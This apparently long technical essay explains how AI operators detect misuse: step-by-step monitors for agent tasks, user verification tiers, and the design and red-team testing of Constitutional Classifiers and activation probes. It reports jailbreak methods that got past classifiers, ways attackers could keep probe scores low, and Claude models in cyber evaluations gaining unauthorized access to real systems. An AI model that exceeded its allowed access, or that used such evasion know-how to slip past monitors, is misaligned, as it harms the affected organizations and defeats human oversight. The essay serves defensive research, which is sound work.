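A detector that scores each step alone can miss an attack even if every score is correct. Suppose an office agent reads the payroll folder in 10% of harmless tasks and 10% of malicious ones, and sends files to an outside address in 10% of each. Neither step alone is evidence of malice. But 1% of harmless tasks include both steps, compared with 8% of malicious tasks, so the combination has a likelihood ratio of 8. Adding the two scores would not reveal this, because both are neutral. The detector has to consider what the agent read earlier when it scores the step that sends files.

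A monitor can do this by updating the odds after every step:

odds after *n* steps = base odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

Here *r*ₖ measures how much more common step *k* is in malicious tasks than in harmless tasks that began with the same steps. If the agent reads the payroll folder and then sends files out, *r*₁ is 1 and *r*₂ is 8. The formula also combines weak evidence from many steps. Eight steps with a ratio of 3 each give a product of 6,561, but a detector that flagged only steps with a ratio of at least 20 would let all eight through. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test of this kind in the 1940s, and factories used it to decide when they had inspected enough of a batch.

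Accumulating the evidence also limits false alarms on long tasks. If a detector falsely flags 0.1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, it has an 18% chance of stopping a harmless 200-step task. A monitor that stops a task only when the running product reaches 1,000 will stop at most 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks, however long they are.

This guarantee requires the ratios to be correct. A real monitor has to estimate them, probably from few genuine attacks, and errors in the estimates multiply along with the ratios. The evidence may also arrive late. In the payroll example, it comes with the step that does the damage, so the monitor has to check each tool call before it runs. Feng and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to test monitors that follow a whole task, but the only one they ran was the judge that had been given the attacker's goal. Their results show that the tested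 guards are inadequate, but not how well a monitor built for agent tasks would do.

### Context that the user supplies

Suppose a user claims to be a professional security tester, uploads a letter of permission from a client, and works in a folder with the client's name on it. If each of these is four times as common among harmless users as among attackers, each has a ratio of 1/4. But an attacker who is willing to make the false claim can also forge the letter and name the folder, so the three are not independent evidence. If everyone who does one of these things does all three, the ratio for all three together is still 1/4. Multiplying the three ratios would give 1/64, which overstates the evidence of innocence.

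The same problem affects what an agent finds on a user's computer. A user can set up a private copy of someone else's system, and the copy looks the same whether they plan to repair the original or attack it. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how researchers from the security company Hacktron used Claude models in a July 2026 operation that took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They developed the attack on a local copy of the software behind OpenAI's public forum, then used it on the forum, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. OpenAI's bug bounty programme explicitly excluded testing on that forum.

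The Hacktron researchers reported their findings the same day, and OpenAI paid them $6,500 for the flaw on its side. TechRadar, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that they used a special version of Anthropic's Claude for "qualified cybersecurity practitioners". Evidence that a user is a genuine professional does not show that they have permission to attack a particular target.

Context can also be wrong when nobody intends to deceive the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model in a cyber evaluation reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. A monitor that relied on the label "evaluation" to judge whether these actions were acceptable would not have stopped them.

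An operator can get independent evidence of permission only from someone other than the user. It could, for example, contact the client, or ask the owner of a website to place a code there to show that they approve the test. Anthropic requires in-house teams applying for its programme for offensive security work to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but this confirmation comes from the applicant, so it isn't independent.

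### Account history

An operator can also look at how an account has behaved over time. A long record of ordinary work is harder to produce than a sentence claiming good intentions, and it carries over when the user starts a new conversation. Anthropic is adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards to reduce false alarms, though it does not list them. The record also supports enforcement after misuse has occurred. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

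Repeated flags on one account can come from a user's ordinary work. If a detector flagged every harmless user's requests at an average rate of 1%, ten flags in 100 requests would suggest misuse. But a security engineer whose normal work is flagged 30% of the time will collect about 30. The operator should not treat these flags as independent evidence, because they share a cause, the engineer's job. Comparing the engineer with other engineers would be better, but that requires knowing who the engineer is.

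A clean history also has limits as evidence of good intent. New customers don't have one, and an attacker can buy or steal an account that does. An attacker can also use an account normally for months before making a harmful request.

### What the verification programmes check and unlock

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that loosen their safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. In October 2026 the company replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants.

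| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, including exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

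Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide their legal name, address and business registration number. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work. A testing firm can submit a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

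Much of this evidence comes from bodies the applicant doesn't control, so it can shift the odds in the formula more than a typed claim can. Anthropic asks for links it can check itself and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Anthropic measured the effect of the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 try ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Because all ten operations were attacks, the test does not measure how often the Defense tier interrupts legitimate defensive work. Anthropic warns approved users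 to expect some mistaken blocks.

Every tier, including those for verified users, prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. Red Team users still face immediate blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption. In the earlier numerical example, the odds of 1 to 4,950 justify answering if answering an attacker would do 1,000 times as much damage as a refusal, but not if it would do 10,000 times as much.

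Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards in place. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organizations access to the company's most capable models for internal research, with safeguards that permit more biological work. This addresses the problem of the vaccine researcher whose request is both legitimate and dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model.

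OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offers models with fewer restrictions to verified users who meet its trust criteria. The company limits one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted security companies and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that a June update made it more permissive and more capable. The updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The gap is small, so the looser restrictions may matter more to many defenders than the extra skill. OpenAI also plans to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

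### What applicants give up

Waiting for a decision is a serious problem in security work. A team that applies while intruders are already in its systems may need help within hours, so even the two-day target for Defense Access would be too slow. Anthropic gives Red Team applicants the Defense tier during their review if they qualify. A company that wants to use the model on customers' systems needs another approval, which takes about a week, for each service it offers.

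Applicants also lose some privacy. An independent researcher may not want to give an AI company their passport, and a security team may be handling confidential records or unfixed flaws. By default, Anthropic retains data from everyone in the cyber programme to look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as specialists accepting closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters.

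Organizations already exempt from data retention for certain Claude models can use the cyber programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. The exemption protects confidential material, but it leaves Anthropic without records that could help it detect misuse of an approved account.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and teams that cannot qualify

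Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. If stolen accounts let 5% of attackers through the check in the earlier example, instead of 1%, the odds that a verified user is an attacker rise from 1 in 4,950 to 1 in 990. That is just high enough to make blocking the better choice again.

A thief could gain a lot from a stolen Red Team account. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5.5 completed 68% of the operations under that tier, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a success rate of 67.6% with no safeguards. The detector would apparently not have hindered a thief on tasks like these. Account theft is a real risk, since the flaws that Hacktron found could have exposed the ChatGPT account of any user who logged in to OpenAI's forum.

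Anthropic tries to make theft harder by requiring more than a password to log in. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access permits software access keys only if they expire within seven days, and after that date it permits no such keys. The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices and background checks. Applicants attest that they have these controls, so the protection the controls provide depends partly on whether the attestation is true.

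Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce the danger from insiders, but an employee who passes a check may later turn malicious or sell access. The lower tier, Defense Access, is also less selective within an organization, since on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user, including those who do no security work. Verified users therefore still need monitoring, and the monitor can use their approved role as context. For example, a penetration tester who starts collecting payroll records should attract more attention than one who stays within the agreed test.

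Tighter requirements keep out more attackers, but they also exclude legitimate teams. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual, however good their record. A new firm may have to wait until its registration is a year old. Another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists further grounds for exclusion, including the laws where an organization operates, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Some of these concerns are reasonable, because a government might force an honest company to help it, but a hospital's security team can also lose access because of the country it works in.

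Vetting users gives AI companies influence over which defenders have the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes. Qualifying for access is probably hardest for small teams with few certificates and little public record, which may most need a model's help. An operator could make it easier by accepting other proof, such as a reference from a national cyber-security agency, or by offering narrower access, which would do less damage if the operator misjudged the applicant.

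## Building the detector

Even an operator that knows a lot about its users needs a detector to score what they write and what the model answers. Anthropic has described in detail two detectors it built, Constitutional Classifiers (2025) and Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026). Much of the newer design addresses weaknesses that attackers found in the older one.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

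Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" for their classifiers that lists permitted and forbidden content. Their published example covers chemical weapons. The forbidden list includes acquiring, producing and weaponizing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly, and evading the controls on buying them. The permitted list is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and wastewater treatment.

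The permitted list even includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because the researchers wanted this detector to recognize only one danger. The detector should let a request for help with counterfeiting through, and the guarded model has to refuse it based on its own training.

A language model then wrote examples for every item on both lists. Ordinary chat models would refuse to write the harmful ones, so the researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote requests, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

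Synthetic examples suit this job because real attempts to make chemical weapons are too rare to supply a training set. They also make the policy easy to change, since the developer can edit the rules and generate new data. But the requests a model generates may differ from those users actually send. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve later classifiers.

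The next step is augmentation, which means rewriting each example in ways that keep its meaning. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the accompanying standing instructions, and recast the examples in the style of known jailbreaks. A classifier trained on many forms of the same forbidden request is less likely to depend on one wording. The researchers also had a model invent new attacks, but found that poor ones could make the classifier worse, so they recommend keeping only attacks that get a harmful answer out of the helpful-only model.

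Finally, the researchers added harmless material from outside contractors to reduce false alarms. In their experiments, recall at a fixed false-positive rate generally rose with classifier size, the amount of training data and the number of augmentation methods.

### Training a classifier to stop an answer midway

The input classifier processes the whole request and outputs its classification as the next token. The output classifier has to score the answer after every token, so the researchers added a small layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a probability of harm.

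The training labels apply only to complete answers, so every partial answer takes the label of the answer it belongs to. For an answer of *T* tokens with label *y*, training minimizes

loss = Σₖ BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ) + λ × next-token loss,

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *T*, and *p*ₖ is the estimated probability of harm after *k* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log *p*ₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₖ) for a harmless one, so it is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. The last term is the usual loss for predicting text. It keeps the network from straying too far from what it already knows about language, and λ sets how much it counts.

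A harmful answer can start with the same polite sentence as a harmless one, so this loss asks for a high score and a low score on the same words. What matters in use is the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed the prediction gradually during training:

*p*ₖ = (1 − ω) *s*ₖ + ω max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ).

Here *s*ₖ is the classifier's score at token *k*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Once ω is 1, training penalizes the classifier for one high score in a harmless answer at every later token, just as one high score would end the answer for a user. Starting with ω at 1 could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive any correction.

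The output classifier can stop an answer after the user has already seen something harmful. The researchers ran a later version of the system on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, and it blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer the output classifier had stopped, they used a model to judge whether the part the user would have seen was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. If we add the 3.3% that the system never blocked, up to about 4.5% of attempts could have given the attacker something harmful.

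### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic tested prototype classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They tried to find one method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in all.

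The widely quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is a cautious estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated an average of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) by counting activity in the usage logs and calibrating it against participants' own reports.

A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a list of details from an unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports contained at least half the detail on all ten questions, although nine did on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met that standard on more than five questions. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

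The result calls for caution mainly because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. It was too strict to use in a product, so the result is weak evidence about a system that could be. The grading also overrated some partial successes, because many of the best-scoring reports won points with long answers or with questions reworded until they were nearly harmless. On the other hand, the participants knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed, advantages that a real attacker might not have.

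The researchers also replayed a tenth of the participants' queries against systems with different layers of protection.

| System | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low for a model that doesn't refuse. Participants had probably altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for. Even so, trained refusal stopped few of the attacks that did work, and the classifiers stopped most of them.

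To estimate how much partial answers help a novice, Sharma and colleagues imagined a process with 50 steps that must all succeed. They assumed a novice has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Without safeguards, the novice would complete the whole process 7.7% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If 20 of the 50 answers have only half the detail, as the researchers assumed for their best participant, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 million. This calculation treats each step as a single independent attempt. Real novices could ask follow-up questions when a step failed, so the true reduction would probably be much smaller.

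### A usable version and its public test

For the improved system, the researchers fine-tuned the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also expanded the list of permitted content and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. This version refused over 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, which used methods absent from the training data.

On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, but few people ask them, so they have little effect on the average. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

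The low refusal rate also depended on the narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% on production traffic.

Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants succeeded on the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close but had to feed in parts of the last answer and adapt the method to some of the other questions. The four received $55,000 in total.

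The public test was easier in two ways than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in production it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. Even so, one participant broke the defence within a week, so it needed improvement.

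### Judging the request and the answer together

The original system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and neither evaluated the question and reply together. Suppose a user describes two tools and asks which one opens a locked suitcase, and the model replies, "The blue one." The output classifier receives only the reply, which can't be interpreted without the question. The input classifier receives the question but has to predict the reply.

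Sharma and colleagues knew about this weakness and had trained the input classifier to block requests that would make the answer impossible to understand on its own. Anthropic reports that two families of attack still worked in later testing. One scattered a harmful request among harmless-looking pieces, and the other got the model to disguise its answer.

These attacks often made the model's answers worse too. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, some attacks lowered the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it much less, so an attacker had reason to keep looking for a better attack.

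Cunningham and colleagues closed the gap with their exchange classifier. In their tests with human attackers, it reduced the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half. It also reduced refusals in production from 0.073% to 0.038%, perhaps because a request can also show that an alarming answer is innocent. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced.

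### Using a cheap detector to decide what needs a closer look

Almost all exchanges are harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every one wastes most of its work. A cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive stages and *e* is the share of exchanges that the cheap stage sends on. If the stages cost 1 and 20 units and the cheap one sends on 5%, the average cost is 2 units instead of 20.

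The first detector, which uses less compute than the second, can raise many false alarms, because the user never notices them unless the second detector agrees. But it must not miss harmful exchanges, because the second detector only checks what the first one flags. If the first detector catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. The operator should therefore set the first detector's threshold low and rely on the second to clear harmless exchanges.

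Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used two exchange classifiers of different sizes. It needed less than a fifth as much computation as a single large classifier, with almost the same rates of refusal and serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI also uses two stages, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks only whether the subject is dangerous, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. A subject filter sends nearly everything a virologist writes to the second stage. This takes more computation, but it need not cause refusals if the second stage is accurate.

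### How a linear probe works

The cheapest first stage doesn't need a separate language model at all. At every token, each layer of the guarded model produces a long list of activations. A linear probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*.

Here **a**ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probability of harm is then

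*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)).

With two activations of 0.5 and 2, weights of 1 and 1.5, and a constant of −2, *z* is 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1.5, so the probability is about 82%. A real probe uses far more numbers. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer requires about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, requires about 8 billion.

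The score of a single token is unreliable, so the probe averages over the last 16:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

When the detector is in use, the researchers replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then stores only one number between tokens.

Training a probe raises the same difficulty as training the output classifier, because only the whole exchange has a label. The researchers solved it by giving most weight to the moments that the probe already finds suspicious:

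loss = Σₜ *q*ₜ × BCE(*y*, *p̄*ₜ), with *q*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ),

where *p̄*ₜ is the probability that corresponds to the averaged score *z̄*ₜ. Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −2, −2 and 3 at three points. The last point gets 98.7% of the weight and the others 0.7% each. The probe can therefore keep a low score for a harmless opening without being punished for it. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious moment, the one most likely to stop the answer by mistake.

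The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, with labels from a larger classifier. Using more than about a quarter of their training data did not improve it. They then compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had sought information about weapons of mass destruction. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it used every layer, and more when it used fewer. It beat a very small separate classifier and nearly matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

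Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so one could more often make up for the other's mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, which can make results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well. More importantly, they counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, which they acknowledge may understate the attack success rate.

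### The production system

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. It then judges those exchanges by a weighted sum, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so it cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the classifier checked.

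The following table compares this system with the earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Added computation (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
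| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Two abstracts of the paper give different headline figures because they report on different systems in the table. One gives a 5.4-fold saving in computation, a refusal rate of 0.036% and 560,000 queries. Its saving and refusal rate are those of the cascade without a probe (150 divided by 27.8 is 5.4). The other, which Cunningham and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes the final system and gives a 40-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.05% and over 1,700 hours of attacks. Both savings are relative to the single exchange classifier.

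According to Anthropic's summary, the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which fits the table if the first generation added 23.7%. The summary's claim that the refusal rate fell 87% from the original classifiers is less convincing, because it rests on comparing 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025 on a small sample. On production traffic, the original design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop is closer to a third. The final system refuses more than the cascade without a probe, and its clearest advantage is its low compute use.

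Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One discovery is too few to rank the designs with confidence. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would still turn up one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, the figure is 48%, so the last improvement in the table could easily be chance. (Both calculations assume that discoveries are independent.)

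Anthropic also changed the tests for the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the marking scheme, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The extra help probably made the attackers more effective and the test harder for the newer systems, but answers to the new questions may have been harder to obtain.

### False alarms from technical vocabulary

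A probe trained to focus on the most suspicious part of a text can learn to react to single words. Vaccine researchers and attackers both name pathogens, so a single pathogen name may be enough to stop a harmless answer. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make probes depend on more than one piece of evidence. The team, several of whom work at Anthropic, started from the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++.

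During training, their version uses the mean of the eight highest of the 16-token averages in an exchange as its prediction, so a harmful label requires those eight to be high on average. They also penalized wide variation among the suspicious scores in harmless exchanges, since an isolated spike in harmless text is usually a false alarm. They didn't apply this penalty to harmful exchanges because real harm can appear in separate places, and penalizing variation there tended to make detection worse.

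In biology tests, the best new probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than the older one at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is a relative gain, so if the older probe caught 60%, the new one would catch about 81%. Results in chemistry were more modest. The new training raised AUROC, weighted toward low false-positive rates, by about two to three percentage points across three models. Most of the gain came from using eight averages. The penalty added less than one point, within the variation between training runs for some of the models.

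The method may require less separate evidence than its description suggests. Neighbouring 16-token averages overlap, so one token with a very high score raises 16 of them and could account for all eight averages that the method uses. He and colleagues acknowledge that the probe still gives false alarms in long expert conversations full of technical terms, where many passages look suspicious for innocent reasons.

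How the probe compared with separate classifiers depended on the subject. With Llama 3.1 8B, it roughly equalled a fine-tuned classifier in biology, scored higher in chemistry (76% against 66%), and scored lower on a broader collection of high-stakes conversations (67% against 74%). The broader collection had looser rules and much shorter conversations, which gave the probe less evidence to add up.

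Another experiment tested encoded requests. When the guarded model could not decode them, the probe did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 60%. After the researchers trained the model to decode them, the unchanged probe reached up to 98.85%. A probe can thus recognize a disguised harmful request, but only if the guarded model can interpret it. All these attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that an attacker who knew about the probe could shape a request to keep the probe's score low.

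### Reading harm from one layer to the next

The probes above combine all layers in a single sum. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) instead looked at how signs of harm build up from the first layer to the last. Their detector, HERALD, reads the layers only at the request's last token, before the model starts to answer.

For each layer, the method finds the direction in the activations that best separates harmful from safe training prompts, taking into account how much prompts vary within each group. It then measures how closely a new request points in that direction:

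*p*ₗ = (**h**ₗ · **v**ₗ) / (‖**h**ₗ‖ ‖**v**ₗ‖),

where **h**ₗ is the list of activations at layer *l* and **v**ₗ is the harm direction for that layer. The result lies between −1 and 1. For harmful requests it tended to start near zero and rise steadily through the layers, while for harmless ones it stayed flat or wavered. HERALD summarizes this curve in seven numbers, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it first becomes high. A tiny neural network turns the seven numbers into a verdict.

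Averaged over eight collections of prompts, HERALD achieved an F1 of 0.893 with the model OLMo2-7B, compared with 0.878 for the best of four separate guard models. With the three other models, it scored between 0.847 and 0.863, below that guard. On a set of jailbreaks, the results show HERALD beating all four guards only with OLMo2-7B, at 0.984 against 0.969, although Mohammad and Bayazıt write that it did so with every model they tried. They do not name the guards, so readers cannot check how strong they were.

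Most of the performance comes from the last layer. With OLMo2-7B, the final value alone gave an average F1 of 0.878, and adding the other six values raised it by 0.015. They helped slightly more on jailbreaks, where they raised F1 from 0.963 to 0.984. HERALD did worse than the best guard on real chatbot conversations and on OpenAI's moderation data, and the researchers suspect that harm in those datasets depends more on context.

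Mohammad and Bayazıt also used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and did not report recall at a very low false-positive rate, which is the figure that matters most in practice. If a service can tolerate only one refusal in 2,000 exchanges, its operators cannot tell from an F1 of 0.893 how many attacks the detector would catch at that setting.

HERALD was trained on prompts that people or models had labelled harmful or safe, not on the senders' purposes, so describing it as a way of reading "intent" may also be misleading. A probe uses activations that the model computes from the text it receives, so it is no better than any other detector at telling apart people who send the same text in the same context.

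### Choosing between the four kinds of detector

The table below compares the designs. The delays describe a chatbot that shows its answer as it writes.

| Detector | What it sees | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input classifier | The request and any earlier messages or files sent with it | A separate model reads the whole input, which is often much longer than the answer | The first word has to wait if the check must finish before the model starts | Flags alarming words in harmless requests; misses harm that appears only in the answer |
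| Output classifier | The answer so far | A separate model reads every token of the answer | Little, but some harmful text may appear before the stop | Misses an answer that looks harmless without the request |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer so far | The highest: 50% more than separate input and output classifiers in Anthropic's tests | Little, with the same risk of a late stop | Still makes mistakes when a legitimate exchange closely resembles a harmful one |
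| Linear probe | The guarded model's activations | Almost nothing, because the model has already computed them | Almost none | Flags technical vocabulary; may miss what the guarded model fails to understand |

Input length can greatly affect the cost of running a separate classifier. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues used to estimate costs, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so a classifier that reads the input has roughly 30 times as much text to process as one that reads only the answer.

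A probe, such as the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the activations of one particular model, so a developer who replaces that model also has to train a new probe. The developer can keep a separate classifier, although it may need new examples if the new model writes differently. Companies that rent a model through the internet usually cannot see its activations, so they have to use a classifier that reads the text or rely on the model's developer to run the probe.

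## Checking whether the detector fails on the same inputs as the model

A detector adds protection only when it stops a request that would otherwise get a harmful answer. An operator therefore needs to know the share of successful attacks on the model that the detector would catch. That share can be low even when the detector's overall recall is high.

This is a particular worry for detectors that rely on the guarded model, or on a close relative of it, to decide what is harmful. The circularity argument against them goes as follows:

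1. The operator adds a gate because attackers can corrupt the guarded model's judgement of what is harmful.
2. The detector relies on the same judgement.
3. An attack that corrupts the judgement therefore corrupts the detector's verdict too, so the gate works only when the judgement it backs up is already sound.

Suppose a hotel clerk hands a suitcase to a thief who claims to own it. If the manager's only safeguard is to ask the same clerk whether the customer is honest, the safeguard will fail whenever the clerk believed the story. But it may work if the clerk had doubts but gave in because the customer was pushy.

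The third step therefore needs another premise, that whatever made the model answer also changed the judgement the detector uses. This is true of only some attacks, so the argument can't prove that a dependent detector is useless. It does mean the operator needs evidence from attacks that have already worked on the model.

A detector can depend on the guarded model in four ways. It can be the same model with a different prompt, a model from the same family or with similar training data, or a probe on the guarded model's activations. Its training labels or test results can also come from the guarded model. One system can combine several of these. Anthropic's production system, for example, uses a probe on the guarded Claude model and a classifier based on another Claude model.

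### Blocking attacks that would have failed anyway

Wang and colleagues tested detectors guarding two models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, which refuses far less often. In one test, they gave both models the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts from a collection that people had written and shared. Without a detector, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 78 of the prompts and Vicuna to 474. The table shows the results with a detector that checks the request.

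| Detector | Llama-3: prompts blocked | Llama-3: harmful answers left (of 78) | Vicuna: prompts blocked | Vicuna: harmful answers left (of 474) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradSafe | 401 | 77 | 6 | 471 |
| Gradient Cuff | 942 | 16 | 649 | 193 |
| Llama Guard | 437 | 62 | 437 | 194 |
| WildGuard | 967 | 4 | 967 | 7 |
| GuardReasoner | 991 | 0 | 991 | 0 |

The first two detectors use the guarded model's internal calculations. GradSafe measures how the model's parameters would shift if it were trained to comply with the prompt. Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly. The other three detectors are separate models.

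GradSafe blocked 401 prompts aimed at Llama-3, but this prevented only one harmful answer. On Vicuna it blocked almost nothing, and Gradient Cuff also did much worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that both methods rely on the guarded model's alignment, meaning how well it was trained to avoid harm. The detectors were weakest on the model that most needed them, as expected from the circularity argument.

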